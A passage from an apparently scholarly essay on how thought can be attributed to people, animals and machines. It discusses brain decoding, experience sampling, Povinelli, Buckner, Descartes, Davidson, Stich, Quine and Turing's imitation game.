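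Agreement between measures can support the conclusion that a person had a thought without being asked to, as in T12's arrow tasks. The researchers predicted which tasks would lead her to use words, and the decoder succeeded on the three-arrow task and failed on the other two, as they expected. She said she could switch between remembering in words and in pictures, and her brain signals changed when she did. Decoders trained on her attempts to speak aloud also worked while she was silently remembering. Each piece of evidence has weaknesses, but they are unlikely to all mislead the researchers in the same direction.

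Researchers can use one measure to correct another only if the two don't have the same error. Two decoders trained on the same captions may both miss whatever the captions leave out. Researchers can reduce this risk by letting people choose what to think about. In *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep*, people with electrodes deep in their brains watched an episode of the TV series *24* and then recalled it freely. The researchers could compare the activity of individual neurons with what each person chose to mention, but they still had to rely on speech to find out what the person was remembering.

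Decoding also does not show what a thought causes. The activity that reveals the walker's memory of the fountain might have no influence on which way she turns. To find out, researchers would have to change that activity and see whether she changed direction. This is much harder in a human brain than in a language model, where researchers can alter the numbers it computes. Farah mentions an experiment of this kind on pain, in which rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex still pulled their feet away from electric shocks but were more willing to put up with them to stay in the dark, which rats prefer. The researchers learned what the region does from the rats' behaviour, which is the kind of evidence that brain measurements were supposed to replace.

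A useful next test would combine a decoder with Hurlburt's beeper. A person with implanted electrodes would go about an ordinary day and, at each beep, write down any words she had just been saying to herself. Someone who did not know which notes were hers would then try to match the decoder's output to the right set from among several. Regular success would make both the decoder and her reports more credible, because neither had influenced the other. If the matching failed, either could be at fault, though it would be sensible to suspect the decoder first because decoders still do badly with free thought.

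## Whether doubt about human thought carries over to animals

Nobody can prove that other people think, and people often misreport why they acted. Writers on animal minds have drawn different conclusions from these doubts. Some argue that animals should get the same benefit of the doubt as people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that researchers have held animals to a standard that people rarely meet. Daniel Povinelli argues that if people don't know which thoughts cause their own behaviour, they can't use themselves as a guide to what animals think.

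### The consistency argument

Someone who doubts that dogs think may say that a dog could be a mere machine, since all anyone can observe is what it does. The obvious reply is that people are in the same position:

1. Nobody can rule out that another person is an automaton.
2. It is still reasonable to believe that other people think, so the bare possibility that they are automatons is not a good enough reason to deny it.
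3. Nobody can rule out that a dog is an automaton either, and for the same reason, that behaviour does not guarantee thought.
4. So the bare possibility that a dog is an automaton is not a good enough reason to deny that it thinks.

The only way to avoid this conclusion is to reject step 2 and stop believing that other people think, which hardly anyone is willing to do. But the conclusion only removes one reason for doubting that dogs think. It gives no reason to believe that they do. The same steps would work for a thermostat, and nobody would conclude from them that thermostats think.

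The argument also doesn't answer anyone who has a specific reason to doubt that animals think. Descartes denied that they do, but admitted in a 1649 letter that nobody could be certain either way. He treated animals differently from people because he held that only words or other signs can show an observer that a body, even a human one, has thoughts. He applied the same standard to people and animals, so a critic would have to show that the standard is bad, and radical doubt doesn't help show that.

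Daniel Dennett reportedly made a similar complaint about consciousness, saying that people give other humans moral consideration despite uncertainty about whether they are conscious, but don't always do the same for animals. The report goes back to Paul Waldau's *Animal Studies* (2013). Even if it is accurate, the remark is about how people treat animals and is not an argument that animals are conscious, let alone that they think.

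In *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, Dennett (2005) said he believed, but could not yet prove, that acquiring a human language was necessary for consciousness, in the strong sense of there being a subject that it is like something to be. This condition would exclude nonhuman animals and children who had not learned to talk, though he thought both could be alert, respond to pain and show great cognitive competence. He applied the same condition to humans and animals, as the argument requires. He could still attribute beliefs to animals, because he defined belief in terms of prediction.

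### Povinelli's doubt about the human side of the comparison

Povinelli (2020) doesn't suspect that animals are automatons. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?*, he describes a chimpanzee called Candy using a coconut to crush a mango. He says that explaining this requires crediting her with a mind that plans and remembers what a coconut can do, even when a nearby squabble distracts her. Her expectation that the coconut will crush the mango can be true or false, so it counts as a thought.

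He asks whether Candy also thinks about things that nobody can perceive. In this debate, a first-order state represents things and relations that the animal can perceive, such as a stick touching an apple. A higher-order state represents something that nobody can perceive, such as force, weight or another animal's belief. Candy may know how much effort it takes to lift a coconut but have no concept of weight. She may also know what another chimpanzee usually does when it faces her, but have no idea that it sees.

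*Toward a Science of Other Minds* (2000), by Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone, argues that comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, began with two assumptions. The first is that introspection reliably shows people which mental states cause their behaviour, and the second is that similar behaviour in other species has similar causes. Together they allow a version of Mill's argument from analogy. For example, a man who hides a present from his wife believes that he does so because he is thinking about what she would know if she saw it. He then sees a chimpanzee hide fruit from a stronger rival, and infers that the chimpanzee is thinking about what the rival would know.

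Experiments were supposed to improve on such anecdotes. Povinelli came to think that they often rely on the same assumption about people, as the following argument brings out:

1. To test whether an animal has a certain thought, researchers need to predict what it would do if it had the thought and what it would do if it didn't.
2. They base these predictions on what they believe the thought does in people.
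3. Those beliefs come mostly from introspection and common sense, and may be wrong.
4. If they are wrong, the animal's behaviour may not show whether it has the thought.

In one of Povinelli's own experiments, chimpanzees watched caretakers handle two boxes, one as people handle a heavy box and the other as they handle a light one, and then chose which box to pull. The researchers predicted that chimpanzees with an idea of weight would work out which box was light and pull it, while those without the idea would choose at random. But they had not established that people solve this task by thinking about weight. Povinelli wrote that he and his colleagues were "generally flying blind" about how such ideas affect human behaviour.

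Experimenters often tell Povinelli that this would be a bad way to design a study, but that they don't do it. He replies that most published hypotheses about animals are informal enough to suggest that they do. Still, step 2 is not true of every study. Researchers could take their predictions from a precise computational model, or first find out how people who have the thought behave in the same task. Step 3 is the more interesting claim, because psychologists can test it on people.

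### What adults were thinking while they acted

If people understand one another mainly by thinking about each other's minds, they should think about them often while they are together. *Theory of Mind experience sampling in typical adults* (Bryant, Coffey and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 30 adults. Theory of mind is psychologists' usual name for the ability to attribute mental states, which Carruthers calls mindreading. Each participant carried a handheld device that interrupted them at roughly random moments, about 30 times over ten hours. Each time, they classified their current thought as about an action, a mental state or something else. They also recorded whether it was about themselves or others and whether they were alone, and wrote a short description.

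Participants thought about actions more often than about mental states. They also attributed mental states more often when they were not interacting with anyone. Being with people increased their thoughts about what others were doing, but not about what others believed, wanted or felt. Bryant and colleagues found much the same overall pattern when they coded the written descriptions. Povinelli, one of the researchers, had predicted something like this because he suspects that people deal with each other mostly by responding to what they see and hear, and think about minds mainly afterwards.

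The participants' reports are some evidence for this, but they can't establish it. A man who sees his friend reach for her coat may report a thought about that action, even though he takes it as a sign that she wants to leave. He may also know that she is bored without thinking about it when he is interrupted, just as Harry has an opinion of plaid ties even when he isn't thinking about them. Psychologists still disagree about whether adults represent other people's mental states automatically. If they do, some of these representations may affect how people behave without anyone noticing them.

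The method is also less careful than Hurlburt's interviews, because participants chose quickly from categories the researchers had defined. Hurlburt and Heavey complain that typical experience sampling picks up an "ill-defined mixture" of experience, people's judgements about it and their presuppositions. But most people believe that they constantly think about each other's minds, so their presuppositions might be expected to make them over-report it. That makes the low frequency reported during conversation a little more convincing.

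A thought can also influence an encounter without occurring during it. *Mindreading is an asynchronous joint activity* (2025) argues that thinking about minds mediates people's social lives and enables abilities that would be different without it. Suppose a woman realises on the bus home that her friend felt left out, and invites him to lunch the following week. If the device sounded at lunch, she would probably report a thought about the menu, even though her earlier thought about her friend was why they were there.

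A more direct test concerned joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing together. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* quotes the psychologists Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, who hold that each person must know the other is attending too; otherwise they are only looking at the same thing at the same time. On this account, people in joint attention should know something about each other's minds.

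In *The relationship between joint attention and theory of mind in neurotypical adults* (2017), Shaw and colleagues examined whether people report such thoughts. They asked 20 pairs of adults to find particular kinds of pictures on the walls of a room, a task that encouraged them to communicate without words. The researchers watched on live video and interrupted the pairs at some moments of joint attention and some without it, and participants immediately recorded what they were thinking. Joint attention occurred in 17 of the pairs, but it did not systematically coincide with thoughts about mental states. Shaw and colleagues concluded that the two may occur independently in adults.

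The researchers had identified joint attention from people's behaviour, so Call and Tomasello could reply that some of those moments were not joint attention in Call and Tomasello's sense. Or the participants may have known what their partners were attending to without noticing the thought. Failing to find a connection in so few pairs is also weak evidence that none exists. The study still makes it harder to infer what a chimpanzee is thinking when it looks where another chimpanzee is looking, because adults who are certainly able to think about other minds did much the same thing without reporting such a thought.

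Povinelli calls the two studies "in no way definitive". He points out that even when people reported a thought about a mental state, nothing showed that the thought had caused their behavior. They might have made it up when the researchers interrupted them, as people made up reasons for choosing photographs they had rejected.

### Adults who fail a chimpanzee's test

Povinelli also cites experiments in which Francisco Silva and colleagues gave human adults the kinds of tool problems that Povinelli had given chimpanzees. In one of these problems, the chimpanzee has to use a stick to push food out of a horizontal tube with a trap in the middle. If the chimpanzee pushes from the wrong end, the food falls into the trap. Only three of the nine chimpanzees tested in two studies learned to choose the right end reliably.

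Povinelli and James Reaux tested one of the three, Megan, with the tube turned over, so that the trap was at the top and could not catch anything. She could now push from either end, but on 39 of 40 trials she still used the end farther from the food, as she had when the trap worked. The researchers concluded that she did not understand how the trap functioned, reasoning that she would otherwise have stopped avoiding it.

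Silva and colleagues gave ten students similar tubes with sweets inside. The students avoided a working trap whenever they could. But when the traps were harmless and the sweet was nearer one end, they pushed from the farther end on 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. This moves the sweet the shorter distance, which makes sense whether or not one understands traps. Megan may also have been choosing the shorter distance.

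In another experiment, 19 students looked at diagrams of a table with two rakes, either of which would bring in some food. One side of the table had a hole where the food should not fall in. Depending on the hole's position, 15 or 16 students chose the rake on the side without a hole. Nearly all of them explained that this made them less likely to lose the food. Povinelli and Reaux had expected anyone who understood the hole to have no preference between the rakes.

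Silva and colleagues also described preliminary work with two cats on a similar table. One still had not learned to avoid a working hole after more than 200 trials. The other avoided it almost every time after the first ten trials, and then used both sides equally once the food was placed where it could not fall into the hole. By the standard that Povinelli and Reaux had applied to chimpanzees, this second cat understood holes better than the students did, so Silva and colleagues reasonably concluded that the standard was flawed.

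Povinelli concludes more broadly from these experiments that people rely less on ideas such as force and gravity in their everyday use of tools than they suppose. He also cites a finding by Lucy Cheke and colleagues that children do not outperform crows on certain water-level problems until about age eight. He accepts that people may have the relevant ideas but not use them in these tasks.

The students' behaviour does not support Povinelli's broader conclusion very well. Those who avoided the hole may have done so because they thought the food could fall into it, as they said. In that case a thought about falling did guide their choice, and the researchers predicted the wrong choice from it. But the failed prediction is enough to support step 3 of his argument, because experts designed these tests around what they thought a person who understood the problem would do, and people who understood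 it did something else.

### The reinterpretation hypothesis

Povinelli's explanation of how human and animal minds differ begins with an objection to his view. If a chimpanzee and a person both deceive a rival, it seems unfair to say that the person was thinking about the rival's beliefs while the chimpanzee had only learned what works. Povinelli, Bering and Giambrone call this a double standard in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"*, and acknowledge that it looks even worse because the two species are so closely related.

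Their answer, the reinterpretation hypothesis, is that the behaviour may have the same causes in both species. Deception, grudges and reconciliation evolved long before anybody could think about beliefs. Human ancestors managed them with first-order states, by keeping track of postures, faces, past fights and who was standing where. Later, humans alone evolved the ability to represent mental states. They kept the older abilities and gained a new way of describing the resulting behaviour. On this hypothesis, a man who steps out of his boss's line of sight may be responding to the direction of her face, as a chimpanzee would, and then explaining to himself that he did not want her to know he was there.

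The new descriptions may still be useful. Language Log quotes the three researchers as allowing that higher-order thoughts sometimes cause behaviour directly, sometimes regulate it at a more general level, and in many cases are only convenient descriptions after the fact. Povinelli suggests that the ability could have been worth having even if it made people only slightly more successful at deceiving others. People could also reflect on an encounter afterwards and prepare for the next one, which would fit the Bryant study's finding that people think about minds more when they are not interacting. Povinelli later extended the hypothesis from social behaviour to tools. On this view, people reinterpret the feel of a heavy stone in terms of weight.

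The hypothesis answers the charge of unfairness well. It even fits Sober's argument that related species probably share the cause of a behaviour they both inherited, because the shared cause would be a first-order state. But it combines two claims that need different evidence. The experiments on adults support the claim that people can do a good deal without thinking about minds or forces at the time, but since none included an animal, they can't support the claim that only humans are able to have such thoughts. A chimpanzee might also be able to think about minds but seldom do so.

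### Buckner's lower bar

Buckner starts from much the same facts about people and comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Buckner, in *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum*, argues that researchers have been comparing animals with an exaggerated picture of human beings:

1. Terms such as "theory of mind" are vague. They don't settle how accurately, or in how many kinds of situation, an animal must keep track of others' mental states.
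2. Sceptics about animals settle it by requiring the level of performance that they associate with people.
3. People usually perform well below that level.
4. So an animal can fail the sceptics' standard and still do what people ordinarily do.
5. Without some further reason for the high standard, researchers should not conclude from such a failure that the animal lacks theory of mind.

An example from Buckner shows why the vagueness matters. A low-ranking animal that misses the signs of a dominant one's anger could be killed, whereas running away needlessly does it little harm. It may therefore do best with a way of detecting anger that raises many false alarms. Its poor accuracy would then reflect a sensible balance of risks, and would not show that it was unable to represent anger. The definition of theory of mind does not specify how accurate the animal has to be.

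Buckner calls the mistake anthropofabulation, a blend of anthropocentrism and confabulation. He distinguishes three kinds of anthropocentrism: giving animals tasks that suit people, valuing animals only as far as they resemble people, and defining a mental ability by the human level of it. Anthropofabulation combines the third kind with an inflated view of the human level. In his notation, "ms" stands for a state that represents another's mental state with some unspecified reliability, "ms+" for one that does so as reliably as people typically do, and "ms++" for one that does so as reliably as people do at their best. The mistake is to assume that only "ms++" genuinely represents another's mental state.

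Buckner cites a review of many studies by Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson, who found that people are more likely to explain their own behaviour by beliefs and desires, and other people's by background, personality or circumstances. If people think of animals as "others", they may easily overlook thoughts in an animal that they would attribute to themselves.

As a remedy, Buckner proposes what he calls Hume's Dictum, a rule from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume wrote that when a hypothesis explains a mental operation common to people and animals, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". He complained that philosophers explained the mind in terms of thinking too refined for children and ordinary people, let alone animals. Buckner means the rule to work alongside Morgan's Canon, a later rule against crediting animals with more elaborate thinking than the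 evidence requires.

Taken literally, the rule would beg the question, because people disagree about which operations are common to humans and animals. Buckner therefore applies it wherever a reasonable reading of a vague term would cover both. In those cases, researchers should use criteria that apply fairly to both and that children and ordinary adults can meet. They should avoid relying on speech where they can, give animals experience comparable to that of the human subjects, and be as sceptical of what people say about their own thinking as they are of an animal's behaviour.

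Few comparisons have been fair in this sense. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch, who found that experimenters had compared captive chimpanzees with free-living humans, and apes that had no parent nearby with children who did. The humans also dealt with their own species and often with familiar objects. Such differences can affect the results. Chimpanzees in a 2008 study by Megan Bulloch and colleagues passed some tasks that Povinelli's chimpanzees had failed, possibly because they had more experience working with people.

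Buckner admits that Hume's mention of children is hard to apply. Almost any animal would meet a standard based on what babies can do at six months, and none would meet one based on what people can do at twenty. He suggests using children who are too young to have had the kind of education and culture that nobody could give an animal. This standard is vague, but it's better than choosing an age because it gives the desired answer.

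Buckner mainly criticizes Povinelli, who agrees that people seldom think about minds in everyday dealings. Buckner quotes him as saying that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". Yet Povinelli and Derek Penn define theory of mind as the ability to represent mental states explicitly and reason about their effects across very different situations. Buckner objects that this definition leaves out most of what people do when they understand one another.

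Povinelli reasonably replies that rarely using an ability is different from lacking it. Most adults seldom do long division, but they can when they have to, and a chimpanzee can't. If people can reason about beliefs when they need to and no other animal can, that is an important difference, even if people rarely do it. Buckner accepts that such differences are worth studying, but he objects when researchers reserve the ordinary term "theory of mind" for the rarely used ability and then announce that animals lack theory of mind.

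This makes only part of the dispute a matter of words. The two men could agree to use different names for everyday social understanding and explicit reasoning about beliefs. Whether chimpanzees have either one would still be a factual question, which Hume's Dictum can't answer. But the Dictum can keep researchers from treating a failure at explicit reasoning about beliefs as evidence that chimpanzees lack everyday social understanding.

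### How far the doubt should lower confidence

Neither Povinelli nor Buckner gives any reason to deny that animals think, since both accept first-order thought in chimpanzees. Povinelli's doubt concerns particular, more elaborate thoughts, and a rough calculation can show how much it matters. Suppose a man waits until his rival's back is turned before taking some food, and a chimpanzee does the same. Let *a* be how confident an investigator is that the man acts because he thinks the rival can't see him. Let *s* be the chance that the chimpanzee shares that cause, if it is indeed the cause in people. Let *r* be the chance that the chimpanzee has the thought anyway, if the human behaviour has some other cause. The support for attributing the thought to the chimpanzee is then:

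support = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Nobody has measured these quantities, so all the figures here are illustrative. Let *s* be 0.6 and *r* be 0.1. For an investigator who is 90% confident about the human case, the support for the attribution is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the studies of adults reduce that confidence to 50%, the support falls to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The attribution goes from slightly more likely than not to rather unlikely, but it still has some support.

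How far the support falls depends on the gap between *s* and *r*. Here the gap is 0.5, so each drop of ten percentage points in confidence about people lowers the support by five points. For an animal much more distantly related to humans, *s* might be only 0.2. The support would then fall only from 0.19 to 0.15, because the comparison with people added little to begin with. Doubt about human thought therefore most weakens conclusions about apes, where the analogy had seemed most secure.

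Other evidence can make up for the loss. Suppose researchers find something that is three times as likely if the chimpanzee has the thought as if it doesn't. Support of 0.35 corresponds to odds of 35 to 65, and tripling them gives 105 to 65, a probability of about 0.62. That is higher than the original 0.55, even though the investigator is still at best evenly divided about people. The new evidence must not depend on the same assumption about what the thought does in humans, or the doubt will weaken it too.

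Some of the lost support also goes to explanations that involve simpler thoughts. If the man was really responding to the direction of his rival's face, the chimpanzee may well have been doing the same, and both may have thought that the rival was facing the other way. Povinelli would call this a first-order explanation, and Buckner might say that human social understanding usually works this way.

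Doubt about the human case also affects conclusions that an animal lacks a thought. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers design a test on the assumption that the thought will guide an animal's choice. If they are right, an animal with the thought passes 90% of the time. An animal without it passes 30% of the time, by luck or by some other method. If the assumption is wrong, an animal with the thought also passes 30% of the time. To isolate the effect of the test, suppose the researchers start with even odds that the animal has the thought.

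| Confidence that the thought guides the choice | Chance that the animal has the thought after it passes | Chance that the animal has the thought after it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.36 |

If the investigator is less confident about what the thought does, a pass and a failure are both weaker evidence, and the probability after either result is closer to the initial 0.5. In this example, the evidence from a failure weakens more than the evidence from a pass, though other figures could reverse that.

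This is awkward for Povinelli, because he no longer thinks the usual experiments can show that an animal has higher-order thoughts, but still thinks they can show that it lacks them. He gave up on positive results because of a separate argument about how the tests work, which he calls the Asymmetric Dependency Problem. His doubts about human self-knowledge apply to the negative results too. When Megan kept avoiding a harmless trap, the conclusion that she did not understand it depended on the assumption that someone who understood it would stop, but the students understood traps and kept avoiding harmless ones.

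Povinelli's case rests on more than single failures like hers. In his experiments on weight, chimpanzees quickly mastered many tasks that depended on how hard a thing was to lift, but rarely did what the researchers expected of an animal with an idea of weight. For example, they found it hard to sort objects by weight. A consistent pattern over many different tasks is better evidence than one failure, since a mistaken prediction about one task need not affect the others. But if the predictions all came from the same common-sense picture of human thinking, they could all be wrong. Povinelli himself says it is debatable whether failures of this kind can make a strong argument.

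Taylor (2020) reviews what he describes as growing evidence that New Caledonian crows, which are skilled toolmakers, can't reason about causes they can't observe. A reader can't judge how much a crow's failure shows without knowing how people who can reason this way behave on the same task. Silva and colleagues recommended testing human adults for this reason, which is an easy precaution. The adults should get as little explanation as the animals do, because telling a person how a trap works gives them help that a crow can't get.

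## Language as evidence of thought

The students who avoided a harmless hole could tell the researchers why, but Megan, the chimpanzee who avoided a harmless trap, could not. Some philosophers think her lack of language only deprives people of evidence about her thoughts, while others have argued that a creature without language has no thoughts. Language models produce explanations as fluent as the students', but people disagree about whether those explanations reflect any thought.

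### Descartes's test

Descartes, in *Discourse on the method* (1637), imagined machines that looked and acted like human beings, and gave two tests for telling them apart from people. The first was language. A machine might utter words when something moved its parts, such as crying out that it was hurt when someone touched it in a certain place. But he thought no machine could arrange words in new ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second was general competence. He thought a machine might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, because each of its actions needed its own arrangement of parts. He called reason a "universal instrument" that people could use on any occasion, and thought it practically impossible for one machine to contain enough special arrangements to match it.

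Descartes applied the same tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words, so he did not think a lack of vocal organs explained why animals don't talk. But people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs to make themselves understood. In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, which *Descartes on the significance of language* reproduces, he explained which words or signs he would count as evidence of thought. They had to be relevant to the topic, which excluded a parrot's phrases but not the talk of mad people. They also had to express something other than a passion such as fear or hope. If a magpie's mistress gives it a treat whenever it says "good day" to her, its greeting expresses only its hope of eating.

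In his 1649 letter about animals, printed in his *Correspondence*, Descartes called speech "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body". He thought everything animals do could happen without thought, because people also walk, eat and throw out their hands in a fall without thinking about it. Animals readily show people that they are angry, afraid or hungry, so he reasoned that they would express their thoughts too if they had any.

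Descartes's inference from silence is weak, because an animal might have a thought without the means to express it. A cry is enough to express hunger, but expressing a thought about where the food was yesterday takes a system of signs. The brain-injured patient had given no outward sign of thought until researchers let him answer questions by imagining tennis. Descartes also excluded the passions, but a magpie that really hoped to eat would have a thought in the sense used here, since its hope would be fulfilled if the titbit arrived. He could set the hope aside only because he already believed that an animal's passions were movements of its body and involved no thinking.

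Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, argues that Descartes meant his tests only to expose a lack of reason, never to prove its presence. Newman's modern example is the wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, then comes out and pulls it in. This looks thoughtful, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. A creature using reason would surely have tried something else, so her failure to adapt makes it more likely that the original performance was mechanical too.

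On Newman's reading, Descartes accepted that a machine could imitate reasoned behaviour, and that God, at least, could build one so complex that nobody could expose it as a machine. A machine might therefore pass the tests without having any thoughts. This is hard to reconcile with the letter of 1649, because speech is not a certain sign of thought if a thoughtless machine could produce it. Descartes may have meant only that speech was certain enough for practical purposes. In that case, his confidence depended on what he thought machines could do in practice, and better machines could undermine it.

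### Davidson's argument that belief needs language

Descartes treated language as evidence of thought. In 1982 the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued for a closer connection, that nothing can think at all unless it has a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has beliefs can be surprised, because to be surprised is to notice that things are not as one believed.
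2. To notice this, one must understand the difference between how things are and how one took them to be, which requires the concept of belief.
3. The concept of belief requires language. People learn that a belief can be false by comparing what they believe with what others say.
4. Only human beings have language.
5. So only human beings have beliefs, and since every other kind of thought depends on beliefs, only human beings think.

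Davidson discussed an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't notice, puts its paws on the oak and barks up into the branches. Davidson thought the dog does not believe that the cat is in the oak, although most people would say it does.

Suppose the cat now miaows from the maple, and the dog stops barking, looks round and runs across. It seems surprised. The dog could react like this if it had expected the cat in one place and then found it in another. It would not have to judge that its own expectation had been false, so in Povinelli's terms a first-order state would be enough.

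Davidson could reply that the dog is not really surprised unless it makes that judgement. On that definition, step 1's claim that every believer can be surprised needs a new defence. The claim was plausible when surprise meant reacting to a failed expectation, but it is much less obvious that every believer must be able to reflect on its own mistakes.

Human infants make the second step harder to accept. Babies a few months old look longer at seemingly impossible events, such as one solid object appearing to pass through another. They appear to have expected something different, although they can't talk and there is little reason to think they have the concept of belief. Three-year-olds are a harder case for Davidson because they can talk. A three-year-old will tell her mother that the cat is in the tree, and look for it there. But in tests like Gopnik's, most children of that age can't yet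 report their own earlier false beliefs. If that means they don't yet have the concept of belief, Davidson must say that the child doesn't believe what she has just told her mother. He could answer that she has a rudimentary version of the concept, but he would then have to explain why the dog doesn't have one too.

The evidence against step 3 is more disputed. Some apes have passed tests that seem to require understanding that another individual has a false belief, although apes have no human-like language. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's proposal that an animal could pass by tracking which objects another individual has encountered and where. It could then predict what the other will do without having the concept of belief.

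Step 4 is fairly safe if "language" has the meaning Davidson needs. The philosopher Eva Meijer would extend the word to many forms of animal communication, and researchers have reported elements of grammar in the calls of bonobos. But Davidson's meaning requires signs that let animals contrast one individual's view of the facts with another's, and combining calls according to rules is not enough for that.

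Davidson was probably right that people learn a great deal about error from conversation, because others contradict them. But it doesn't follow that a creature must understand error before it can make one. The dog at the foot of the oak is a plausible example of a creature that is wrong without understanding error.

### What exactly the dog believes

Davidson had another objection to attributing a belief to the dog, which the American philosopher Stephen Stich had raised in 1979. The dog's behaviour is hard to explain without saying that it believes something about where the cat is. But the attribution has to specify what the dog believes, and no English sentence seems right. The dog might believe that the cat is in the oak, in the oldest tree in the yard, in the tree that smells best, or in the tree the cat climbed last time. These descriptions may all fit the same tree, but each gives a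 different belief, since somebody could hold one and reject another.

This puts anyone who studies animals in a dilemma. If they deny that the dog has a belief, they give up the most natural explanation of why it is barking at that tree. If they say it has one, they seem to be claiming that the belief has a definite content that they can't specify.

Davidson held that nobody can have just one belief. To believe that something is a tree, the dog would need general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, have roots and need water. He did not insist on a fixed list, but he thought it made no sense to say that the dog was thinking of a tree at all unless it had a fair number of such beliefs.

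Experiments can rule out some of the candidates. Letting the cat climb a different tree each day would separate "the tree it climbed last time" from "the tree it has just run to". Rubbing the cat's bedding on the maple would show how much the dog relies on smell, and disguising the oak's trunk would show whether the tree's appearance matters. These experiments would not establish that the dog has the concept of an oak. But if nothing the dog does depends on whether the tree is an oak, it is sensible to conclude that its belief is not about oaks as such.

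The dog may also use categories for which English has no ordinary word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it might think of the cat as something to chase or eat, rather than as a four-legged mammal that miaows. Such a thought could still be false, for example if the dog believes the thing to chase is up one tree when it is up another. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp allows that some animals have concepts in a modest sense, because they can recombine their representations and use them when the things represented are absent. She does not think, however, that these representations have the structure of sentences. An investigator can therefore say which object a dog's belief is about and roughly what the dog believes about it, while admitting that "the cat is in the oak" is only an approximate translation.

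Human thoughts, too, can often be put into words only approximately. Hurlburt's volunteer Evelyn found no single exact wording for her wordless thought about the price of internet service. People also don't always meet Davidson's requirement about related beliefs. For example, a small child who thinks trees are not alive can still believe that the cat is in one.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more general doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might refer to attached parts of a rabbit, or to brief stages in a rabbit's life. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before,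 but first has to translate the words for "same" and "this", and those translations can be adjusted to fit any of the three meanings of "gavagai".

In his thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do and still disagree about what the speakers' sentences mean. He thought no further fact would make one manual right. He applied the thesis to neighbours who share a language as well as to strangers. If he was right, no one's thoughts have the exactness that Stich's dilemma requires, so lacking it can't be a reason to deny thoughts to dogs but not to people.

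Quine's thesis is controversial, and many philosophers think that facts about speakers' brains, or about what causes them to use a word, would favour one translation over others. The reply to Stich doesn't depend on Quine's thesis. Speech lets people draw distinctions that a dog has no way to show. If a woman says she believes the cat is in the oak but has no idea whether the oak is the oldest tree, her listener can rule out that she believes the cat is in the oldest tree. It would be hard to rule this out for a dog by experiment. Language therefore allows much more precise attributions of belief, but a rough attribution can also be true or false, and well or badly supported.

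### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing expected a machine that talked well, which neither Descartes nor Davidson had to deal with. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, he gave the other part to a man, so that the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. Most people now understand the Turing test this way.

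Typing hides the contestants' voices and bodies but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, then spends about thirty seconds on the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Turing expected a machine playing the game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

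Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do, so losing the imitation game is poor evidence that a machine can't think. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine played well. On Newman's reading, failing Descartes's test does show that something is a machine, but a machine that passes may only be a better imitation.

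Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator in his imitation game would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. He did not offer this as a definition of thought, and he considered the original question, "Can machines think?", too meaningless to discuss. He expected that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without anyone contradicting them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) likewise stress in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that he did not claim success would logically guarantee thought. The game is a test by agreement, so passing it settles whether a machine thinks only for people who accept the test.

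In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Alan Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view meant that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, and everyone would be entitled to believe that they alone think. Turing observed that instead of arguing about this endlessly, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

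He also pointed out that teachers already use oral examinations, which resemble the game, to find out whether a student understands a subject or has merely learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy contrivance, like playing a recording of somebody reading the poem.

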